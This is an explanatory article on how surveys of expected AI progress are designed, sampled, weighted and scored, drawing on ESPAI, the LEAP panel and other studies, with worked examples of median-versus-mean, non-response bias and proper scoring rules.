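# Surveys of expected AI progress over the next five years: how they are made, what they say and how accurate they have been

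## What surveys of AI progress measure

Surveys of expected AI progress collect people's views, usually as numbers, on how far artificial intelligence (AI) will advance by some future date. The respondents may be AI researchers, economists, company staff, people with a record of accurate forecasting, or members of the public. Academic groups, nonprofit institutes, pollsters and consultancies run the surveys. Many readers work in government and business, where they have to make plans without knowing how capable AI will be in three years. Such polls go back to the early 1970s. Most of the early ones dealt with the distant prospect of machines as capable as people. Questions about the next few years, with answers precise enough to check, came later.

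### What counts as progress

AI progress has no single unit. The narrowest measure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to test different AI models. One benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of mathematics problems that might take a PhD student several days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the monthly survey of the same name (LEAP), which asked experts to predict the highest score any model would reach on FrontierMath by 2030. The median answer was 75%.

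A broader measure is the range of tasks that AI could do if somebody built the system. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 how soon 39 tasks, from folding laundry to coding a payment-processing website from scratch, would be "feasible" for AI. A task counted as feasible if a lab with ample resources could build a system to do it in less than a year, even if no company ever sold such a product.

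Measures of adoption track actual use, such as the share of American work hours in which people get help from generative AI or the share of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. Economic effects, such as changes in growth and employment, are a less direct measure of AI progress than adoption. Murphy and colleagues ask about all of these, as well as the inputs to AI development, such as investment and electricity.

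In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace much confusion to the gaps between these measures. AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will first exist, probably inside the company that developed it, while economists usually forecast when it will show up in productivity or jobs. A researcher who expects human-level AI in 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on work before 2045 can therefore both be right. It is hard to predict from history how long the gaps will be. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing only two to four decades after it began to adopt electric power. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but people can try a product long before their employers reorganise work around it.

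One person can also expect fast progress on one measure and slow progress on another, a difference that a survey would miss if it asked only whether AI will "move fast". Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explained two such answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave a 40% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert on the panel gave about 20%. But he expected driverless cars to provide only 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the experts' 7.3%. He compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to go from city to city and deal with one regulation after another.

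Whole groups show the same split. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three levels that AI capabilities might reach by 2030 and warned respondents that regulation or practical difficulties could delay real use. On average, economists gave a 61% chance to the "moderate" or "rapid" level. Even at the moderate level, AI could do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. Yet the median respondent in every group, including AI company staff, expected annual US economic growth of 2.5%, only half a percentage point above the typical medium-run projection. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. A survey that asked only about capabilities would therefore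 miss most of the reasons they disagree about growth and jobs.

### Opinion, expectation and forecast

"AI will soon get much better at programming" is an opinion that nobody can score, because "soon" and "much better" have no fixed meaning. "In a year or two AI will do programming jobs that take a person half a day" is an expectation with a number in it, so it can be compared with someone else's. In two years the two people could still disagree about who was right, because the statement doesn't specify which jobs count or how often the AI has to succeed.

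A forecast in the strict sense settles those points beforehand, so unlike an opinion it can be proved wrong. In spring 2026 the organisers of LEAP asked for the longest "80% time horizon" that any AI model would achieve by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR measures this as the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, with the survey still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median forecast was about 18 minutes above that result, with more than seven months of the year left.

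Resolution criteria make such a check possible. These are rules, written by the organisers in advance, for deciding what happened. They also let organisers reward accuracy, as Murphy and colleagues do. But even precise criteria are less useful when the forecast date is far off. In the same spring survey, panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, under a detailed definition that covers both performance and cost. The experts' median was 2050, assuming that it happens before 2100. That forecast may be scorable, but it will be little help in deciding this decade whether to trust the forecasters.

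Polls of the public mostly measure opinion, which for some purposes is what a government needs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on a poll in which 64% of Americans chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". People answering this question compare the speed of AI with the speed they would like, so two people who agree on what AI will be able to do in 2028 could still give opposite answers. Experts' answers can also reflect their preferences. Murphy and colleagues warn that respondents sometimes use a forecasting question to express a preference.

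### Probabilities, quantiles and the median respondent

Suppose a test has 100 hard programming problems, and the best AI system now solves 40. A survey organiser asks five people what the best score will be at the end of next year.

The organiser might ask for the probability that the score will be above 80. One respondent, Ana, answers 25%. A score of 85 would not prove her wrong, because she gave a score above 80 a one-in-four chance. Her skill can be judged only over many questions, by checking whether about a quarter of the events to which she gives 25% happen.

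The organiser might instead fix the probabilities and ask for the scores, which makes it a quantile forecast. For 25%, 50% and 75%, Ana answers 50, 60 and 80. She sees a 25% chance that the score falls below 50, a 50% chance that it falls below 60 and a 75% chance that it falls below 80. That leaves a 25% chance of a score of 80 or higher, which matches her earlier answer. The three numbers also show that she is more uncertain about how far the score might rise above 60 than about how far it might fall below it. If the organiser had asked for a single best estimate, Ana would have answered 60, which would not have shown this difference.

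The other four people give central guesses of 45, 55, 70 and 95, so Ana's guess of 60 is the median. The mean is 65, because the guess of 95 pulls it up. Ana could give the median guess on this question and the highest or lowest on the next, though survey reports often speak of "the median expert" as if this were one particular person.

The choice between median and mean can change a survey's result by decades. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked for the year by which there would be an even chance of machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean, and no answer could be early enough to offset them.

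Two kinds of spread are also easy to confuse. Ana's range of 50 to 80 expresses her own uncertainty, while the gap between the guesses of 45 and 95 is disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found a median forecast of 18% for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The typical expert's own range, from the 25% to the 75% quantile, was 9% to 28%. Across the experts, a quarter had central guesses of 9% or lower and a quarter had central guesses of 30% or higher. The two ranges are similar here, but experts who were each very sure of their own forecasts could still disagree widely.

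Superforecasters are people who spent years forecasting events such as elections and wars and finished among the most accurate 2% of participants. The term comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The company Good Judgment Inc. has since added top performers from its own open tournament to the group. Follow-up research found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck does not explain their results. But they earned their reputation mostly in geopolitics, and their accuracy may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than anyone else.

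### From conference polls to monthly panels

In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. A quarter answered that it would take more than 50 years. The polls that Müller and Bostrom list from the following decades mostly surveyed people who happened to be at an event. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, participants voted through wireless devices. Of these, 41% thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than half a century. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence filled in paper forms. They saw an even chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation.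 The two conference polls asked different questions of different audiences, and people who attend a conference about building general AI are unlikely to think it impossible.

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom tried to measure expert opinion better in 2012 and 2013. Some people feared superintelligent machines within decades and others called the idea science fiction, and they wanted to know how expert opinion was distributed. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 responded. But two of the groups were people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise.

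The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts began in 2016, instead polled researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts repeated it in 2022 and 2023, the last time with 2,778 respondents. Grace and colleagues argue that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but concede that skill in AI research is not the same as skill in forecasting. Repeating the survey made it possible to compare answers over time, which the conference polls did not allow. For the 32 tasks worded identically in 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible moved one year earlier on average.

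Forecasting tournaments grew out of interest in who predicts well and whether anyone does so consistently. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought superforecasters and subject experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about long-term dangers, including AI. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of structured debate. Public platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold are similar, but they stay open all the time and let large numbers of people forecast.

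The same institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. The panel answers five or six questions roughly every month, and experts who take part for a full year receive $2,000. Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers see when individuals change their minds, and questions with early deadlines may show who is accurate long before the distant ones come due. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey, on how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. On a scale with a maximum of 10, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

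Surveys of businesses and workers developed separately. Consultancies ask executives about their companies' use of AI, and labour economists ask workers how much of their time involves it. Most of these questions concern the present, so the answers are measurements rather than forecasts, but forecasters use them. For the LEAP question on work hours, panellists saw a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of a study by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030, 18%, was nine times the figure the panellists saw and a little over four times the revised one.

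## Choosing whom to ask and correcting for who answers

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so survey organisers have to decide whose views they want (the target population) and then draw up a list of people they can invite (the sampling frame). Both decisions affect the result.

### Deciding who counts as an expert

The target population for ESPAI is AI researchers. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published the year before at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Anyone can check this rule, and it leaves little room for the organisers' own view of who is an expert. But it treats a student with one accepted paper the same as a professor with fifty, and it misses engineers who build AI systems at companies and don't publish.

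The choice of venues is also open to dispute. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed to conferences on AI and ethics as the top venues for that subject, and none of them is among the six. Grace and colleagues could test part of this objection because their 2022 survey had covered only two of the six venues. They asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates from authors in the two original venues and the four new ones differed by about three months. But all six venues publish mainly technical work, so the comparison can't show how ethics researchers would have answered.

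The target population for LEAP is the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues drew them from four communities:

- **Computer science:** the most-cited authors on AI, some highly cited people earlier in their careers, and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two big conferences.
- **Economics:** authors of papers on AI, technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of prominent US economists.
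- **Industry:** people who had worked on the leading AI models, and technical staff at heavily funded AI companies.
- **Policy:** research staff from 62 think tanks or teams within them.

Invitees could suggest other candidates, and the organisers asked each invitee to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. Most of the public group had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies.

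ESPAI's sampling frame suits someone who wants to know what researchers in the field believe, while LEAP's is better for learning what prominent advisers would tell a minister. The choice among the four communities may matter little for forecasts, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between them, rarely statistically significant. An online survey open to anyone, such as AI Digest's, has no sampling frame because its respondents select themselves. People who survey businesses have to decide which firms to approach and who should answer for each.

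### Getting people to answer

People who care about a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it. To reduce this bias, Grace and colleagues described their topic only as "the future of AI progress". They announced the survey beforehand and sent at least four reminders. They also tested payment by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. Payment can also reduce bias, because it attracts people who have no strong feelings about the future of AI but are willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey for $50.

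Taking part in LEAP is more work. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each monthly survey and receives about $167. The hourly rates are not far apart, at roughly $190 for ESPAI and $230 for LEAP. The number of experts who completed a LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, then by another 4% by the third.

Of ESPAI's 20,066 addresses, 1,607 failed. The other 18,459 yielded 2,778 responses, or 15%. That is respectable for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but in which a survey sent to more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. For LEAP, the counts that Murphy and colleagues published imply about 7%: 280 participants from a full list of 4,013 experts. The rate was 11% in policy and only 3.5% in industry. (The panel's total of 339 experts is higher, presumably because it includes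 people who joined on someone's recommendation.)

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey, which the team ran from University College London in the summer of 2024. The first report on it, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), called it the largest survey of AI researchers to date. The team collected names from papers posted since 2020 in four AI-related categories of the online repository arXiv. They invited 99,516 authors, sent two reminders and did not pay respondents. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed the 4,260 who finished and also confirmed their consent.

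The London survey's response rate depends on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on ESPAI's methods, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, gives the London survey's rate as 4%, which matches the number of responses analysed. Counting only people who finished, the rates are 5% for the London survey and 14% for ESPAI.

### Why a bigger survey can be just as wrong

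The London survey has about 1,500 more respondents than ESPAI. A larger sample reduces the error that comes from chance in who is sampled, but not the error that arises when people who answer think differently from people who don't.

Suppose that a survey invites 100,000 researchers, who are evenly split on whether AI will be able to do a certain job by 2030. If 6% of those who expect it and 3% of those who doubt it respond, the organisers receive 3,000 replies from the first group and 1,500 from the second. They report that 67% of researchers expect AI to be able to do the job, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, when the true figure is 50%. If they had invited a million researchers and the response rates were the same, they would have received 45,000 replies and still reported 67%, with a margin of 0.4 points. A random sample of only 100 researchers in which everyone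 answered would have a margin of about 10 points, but its estimates would centre on the true 50%.

The error that non-response causes in an average or a percentage equals the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the gap between those who did and those who didn't. With a gap of 10 points, a response rate of 15% produces an error of 8.5 points and a rate of 4% produces one of 9.6. ESPAI's higher response rate is therefore a small advantage in itself, and evidence that the gap is small would matter much more. AI Impacts has a stronger objection, which is that O'Donovan and colleagues in London do not appear to have reported any effort to reduce or measure the bias, though they do acknowledge that people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to represent all AI researchers perfectly.

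### Who stays away and how that changes the answers

Grace and colleagues looked for such a gap by taking random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and searching public sources for their gender, region, citations, type of employer and PhD start year. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

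Having too few respondents from one group distorts a survey's result only if that group answers differently from the rest. The dates respondents gave differed most clearly by where they had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so having too few of them makes the survey's date too late, but only slightly. They made up about 39% of those who gave a date and a region. If they responded at the same reduced rate as people now in Asia, they should have made up about 46%. Adding those seven percentage points would bring the average date forward by less than a year. Respondents who had studied in Asia also gave a median chance of 10% to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, compared with 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. A fuller response from Asia would therefore also raise the estimates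 of risk.

Women gave lower chances than men to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Because women were underrepresented among respondents, the survey overstates the chances of both extremes, but only slightly, since only about one in ten researchers on the list is a woman.

Mitchell, who was invited but did not take part, suspected that junior people answer more because they have less email to deal with. The citation figures support the idea that junior people answer more, but neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on HLMI dates. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave a chance of 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was 48% among people with 20 or more years in their field, so if veterans are underrepresented, the survey slightly overstates concern.

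Industry researchers are the most underrepresented group, but this seems to affect the results little. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome, 5%. The industry median for an extremely good outcome was slightly higher, about 13% against 10%, so having too few industry respondents makes the survey slightly too pessimistic.

### Are worried researchers overrepresented?

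Public sources show where people work, but seldom what they think about the dangers of AI. Critics suspect that researchers who fear AI are more eager to take part in ESPAI, and that this inflates its headline estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. LEAP provides some support for the suspicion. Murphy and colleagues identified experts who had ties to Effective Altruism (a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited resources) or whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. This group made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents.

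Grace answers the charge in detail for AI Impacts. The invitation did not mention risk. It did link to earlier surveys and name some of the organisers, which could have revealed the subject, but when she varied the institutional logos in 2022, the response rate stayed at 8% to 9% before reminders. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment. Few people left when they reached the questions about extinction, since 95% of those who answered anything got to the end. Even if the least worried 5% had quit and another 5% had skipped the question, the median answer would still be 5%. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction first comes up on the third page.

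Her most convincing evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject, since they are unlikely to have joined the survey to make a point about it. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given it little or very little thought still put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at a median of 5%.

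This protects the median but not all the other figures. On the extinction questions, respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject gave a median of 9%. If they were also more likely than others to respond, the survey overstates the average probability and the share of researchers who give 10% or more. Grace and colleagues also include a table in which 71% of those who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. That table can't be right, because another in the same paper gives a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

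Grace's comparison also leaves out people who have thought little about the subject and ignored the invitation. In 2024 she gave nonrespondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 of the tens of thousands did so, and two of those said they had declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

There is less evidence about the pace of progress, because the argument has mostly been about risk. Grace and colleagues break down the HLMI dates by region, citations, venue and time in the field, but not by how much thought respondents had given the subject. If people who follow the question closely expect faster progress and are also more willing to answer, ESPAI's dates are too early. The shortage of respondents in Asia makes the dates too late, and the size of the combined effect is unknown.

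### Reweighting the answers

According to Murphy and colleagues, earlier surveys of AI experts often collected data on respondents' traits but did not use them to correct the overall results. For LEAP, they borrow a method from opinion polling that gives more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented ones. In the simplest version, each respondent's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the respondents.

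LEAP's published counts can illustrate the arithmetic of weighting, although its actual weights are more complicated. One table gives both the number of experts on the initial list, 1,773, and the number of participants, 280.

| Community | On initial list | Participants | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 (25.6%) | 61 (21.8%) | 1.18 |
| Economics | 391 (22.1%) | 66 (23.6%) | 0.94 |
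| Industry | 561 (31.6%) | 57 (20.4%) | 1.55 |
| Policy | 367 (20.7%) | 96 (34.3%) | 0.60 |

Policy experts are 20.7% of the list but 34.3% of the participants, so each policy expert's answer gets a weight of 20.7 ÷ 34.3, or about 0.6. Each industry participant's answer gets a weight of about 1.55. If every policy expert forecast that AI will assist in 20% of work hours and everyone else forecast 30%, the plain average would be 26.6% and the weighted average 27.9%, so reweighting would move the result by little more than one point despite the 10-point gap between the groups.

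Weighting also makes the result somewhat less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. These 280 participants give about as much precision as 249 equally weighted ones would, by the usual formula, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

In the actual weighting, Murphy and colleagues give each of the four communities a quarter of the total weight, whatever its share of the list. That step alone would give a policy expert a weight of about 0.73 and someone from industry about 1.23. They also weight the respondents to match the initial list on age, experience, gender, continent, education, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a top AI lab. The technique, called raking, adjusts the weights for one trait at a time, first until the ages match, then until the genders match, and so on. Each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier ones,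 so the computer repeats the cycle until all the shares are close to their targets.

Raking reduces the share of people with ties to Effective Altruism from 28% to 12% of the total and raises the share of employees of top labs from 8% to 16%. But in each of the first three surveys, the median change in the experts' forecasts was zero. The largest change on any forecast was 0.38 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. For LEAP at least, the surplus of people with ties to Effective Altruism does not explain the results.

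Weighting can correct only for traits that the organisers know for both the respondents and the people on the list. It also assumes that, within each group, those who answered think like those who didn't. That assumption is hardest to accept for the top AI labs. Weighting doubles the influence of their employees, but fewer than thirty of them answered. If the lab staff who expect the fastest progress are too busy to take part, or their employers discourage it, giving their colleagues extra weight won't recover the missing views. Several panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so the panel loses some of the best-informed answers.

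Weights also cannot represent people whom the organisers never listed. Murphy and colleagues accept that experts outside their sampling frame may hold different views, and that the traits they match on may not capture all the variation in opinion. Giving each of the four groups a quarter of the weight is a choice, since no census shows what share of the world's AI experts are economists. Organisers who thought that people in industry knew more about the next five years could use the same method and give them half the weight.

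## Writing questions that can be scored

To write a question that can be scored, the organisers of a survey have to choose a quantity, a date and a data source. Answers to "Will AI be much better by 2031?" cannot be scored because the question specifies no quantity or data source. The organisers also have to decide in advance what they will do if the source changes or disappears.

### From a vague question to a precise one

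In LEAP's question about FrontierMath, for example, "AI" becomes the best-scoring model from any developer, and "much better" becomes the percentage of problems it solves, which respondents forecast themselves. "By 2031" becomes 1 January 2031. The scores come from Epoch AI, the research group that developed the benchmark. Respondents also see a starting value, which was 19% in April 2025.

LEAP's question includes rules for problems that could otherwise cause disputes over the result in 2031. When the organisers wrote it, Epoch AI was adding a tier of harder problems. Scores on the enlarged set would not be comparable with the old ones, so Murphy and colleagues count only the original three tiers. If Epoch AI changes the set in some other way, the organisers will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If models score above 90% and Epoch AI stops publishing results, at least three experts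 from outside the panel will help determine the figure. If a model did well because its training data contained the problems, the organisers may adjust or discard its score.

Terms that require judgment also need definitions. Another LEAP question is whether AI will solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The help is substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important, and probably could not have been produced without AI. For the question to resolve to "yes", the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems, must also report the solution. Forecasters therefore have to predict how fast the institute works as well. If an AI system produces a proof a month before the deadline and the institute takes a year to accept it, the question strictly resolves to "no", and forecasters who were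 right about the mathematics lose points.

Some quantities have no good source. Nobody officially reports the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, so LEAP's organisers estimated it. Waymo, then the only company offering such trips, reported about 36,000 a day. The organisers divided this by their own estimate of 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, which gave 0.27%. For 2027 and 2030 they plan to use companies' financial reports. A mistake in the total number of trips would change every forecaster's score.

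It helps to include an early date so that some forecasts can be checked soon. In late 2025, the median expert on LEAP's panel expected the best 2026 score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on the survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, already showed that models had outpaced most of the near-term forecasts.

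Respondents can interpret even a carefully worded question in different ways. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because, despite extensive vetting, forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

### What precise questions leave out

The things organisers can measure often differ slightly from what their readers want to know. One LEAP question is about how far AI will spread through physics, materials science and medicine, and it is scored by the share of papers whose abstracts contain at least one AI-related keyword. This method counts papers that criticise the use of AI in their abstracts and misses papers that use AI for all their data analysis but don't mention it there.

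The question on investment has a similar problem. The median expert expected global private investment in AI to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. But the data series mainly covers investment in start-ups, and may miss what listed companies spend on their own research and data centres. An accurate forecast of the series could therefore still be a poor guide to how much money is going into AI.

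Forecasting tournaments are good at questions about what will happen, but officials often need to know what a policy would change. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) call this a "rigor-relevance gap" in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Asking for two forecasts, one if the government adopts the policy and one if it doesn't, is not enough to isolate the policy's effect. Their example is COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. A question about AI progress "if governments regulate strictly" has the same flaw, since governments may regulate most when progress is fastest.

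Organisers can avoid this by telling forecasters to assume that the policy starts at once and everything else stays the same. But then at least one of the two forecasts describes a world that never exists, so nobody can score it.

A survey can also ask an important question that can't be scored. LEAP, for example, asks how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. Murphy and colleagues call that question "inherently subjective" and will not resolve it. They offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations rather than for accuracy.

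### Why an honest answer gets the best score

Organisers also need a rule for turning forecasts and outcomes into scores. For events that either happen or don't, Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

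Suppose Ana, the forecaster from the earlier example, believes there is a 70% chance that some AI model will pass a certain test next year. She can work out the expected score for any answer by giving a weight of 70% to the score she would get if a model passes and 30% to the score she would get if none does.

| Ana's answer | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
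| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A forecaster's best answer is the probability she believes, whatever it is. If she believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from her own uncertainty, and her answer doesn't affect it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

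Some rules that look just as reasonable are not proper. If the organisers did not square the difference, Ana would expect a score of 0.42 from her honest answer of 70% and 0.30 from an answer of 100%. She would do best to exaggerate, as would anyone else whose honest answer was not exactly 50%.

Quantile forecasts need a different rule, and LEAP's penalizes guesses that are too high and too low by different amounts. In the earlier example, Ana's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for a test score were 50, 60 and 80. For the 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point too high and 0.25 for each point too low. These penalties are reversed for the 75% quantile, and for the median the penalty is 0.5 per point in either direction. If the result is 70, Ana's penalties are 5 for the first number, 5 for the second and 2.5 for the third.

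Honesty is again the best strategy. If Ana raised her lowest number from 50 to 51, she would have about a 75% chance of reducing her penalty by 0.25 and a 25% chance of increasing it by 0.75. These cancel out on average, so she gains nothing by changing the number.

For LEAP questions that take only one number, the score is the square of the difference between the answer and the result (the squared error). The best answer is then the respondent's probability-weighted average of the possible results, which can be far from their median.

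### Paying for accuracy

Most of what LEAP's panelists earn does not depend on accuracy. Experts receive a flat fee for each survey they complete. Murphy and colleagues also award prizes for accuracy, using the scoring rules above. They put the scores on a common scale before comparing people, so that a difficult question or one with large numbers doesn't dominate. Answering an extra question never reduces anyone's chance of a prize. Separate prizes go to the best written explanations. People and language models judge these together, using criteria that the organisers keep secret so that nobody can tailor an explanation to them.

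Prizes can also give panelists a reason to misreport their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule. Imagine that 100 panelists all believe an event has a 70% chance and that only the best score wins money. If they all answer 70%, they tie. A panelist who instead answers 100% has a 70% chance of winning outright. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. Payments that rise in direct proportion to accuracy would not have this effect, but they divide the same money among more people.

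Prizes are also unlikely to make busy professors spend more time on distant questions, because nobody can win one for a 2040 forecast until the 2040s.

The best evidence here that such incentives work comes from an experiment that Karger and colleagues ran in June 2021. They recruited people online and asked them to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and oil prices. They assigned participants at random to three groups, and 1,284 people remained after they excluded those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. In one group, the five people with the most accurate forecasts would win $100 each. In another, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group was told that nobody would score their forecasts and that five winners would be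 drawn at random.

Each group could win the same amount of money, so the experiment tested the effect of tying the money to accuracy. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.34 in the unscored group and −0.53 in the scored group. Seventeen superforecasters who answered the same questions had a median of −0.87. Scoring closed about a third of the gap between ordinary participants and superforecasters. The scored group also spent a little longer on the survey, with a median of 41 minutes against 37.

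This is good evidence that scoring helps people who would otherwise make little effort, but it is weaker evidence about LEAP. The participants earned $5 for the survey, so a $100 prize was worth some effort, and they learned the results within four weeks. A well-paid AI researcher forecasting 2030 may already be trying as hard as she will, or may care more about her reputation than about a prize. The experiment also included no questions about AI, and two of its four authors, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, later helped design LEAP.

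### Predicting what other people will say

The organisers offered one group prizes for matching the superforecasters. This tested a way of scoring questions that have no objective answer, or whose answer will come too late. In a peer-prediction question, respondents predict what other people say now or will say later. The organisers can score these predictions by counting other people's answers, even if they never learn the truth.

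In what Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring, organisers divide good forecasters into two teams, and each person predicts the median forecast of the other team. If everybody expects the other team to work hard and answer sensibly, the best way to predict its median is to work hard on the question itself.

Whether rewarding forecasters for agreeing leads to careful forecasts depends on what they expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all answer zero without thinking, and none of them would gain by changing their own answer. They could also all do a quick web search and agree on whatever it turned up. Lazy answers no longer win if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and believes that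 anyone who does the work will reach the same number. The second condition is hard to meet for questions about AI, because careful people often reach very different numbers.

It can fail in other ways. Forecasters who think the other team is too optimistic have an incentive to report a more optimistic forecast than they believe. Friends on different teams can agree on their answers beforehand, although organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous.

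Private information is probably the most serious problem for AI surveys. To score well, someone who has seen the results of an unreleased model should ignore them if the other team hasn't seen them. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. But the chances aren't independent for a company secret, which the whole team is likely to miss.

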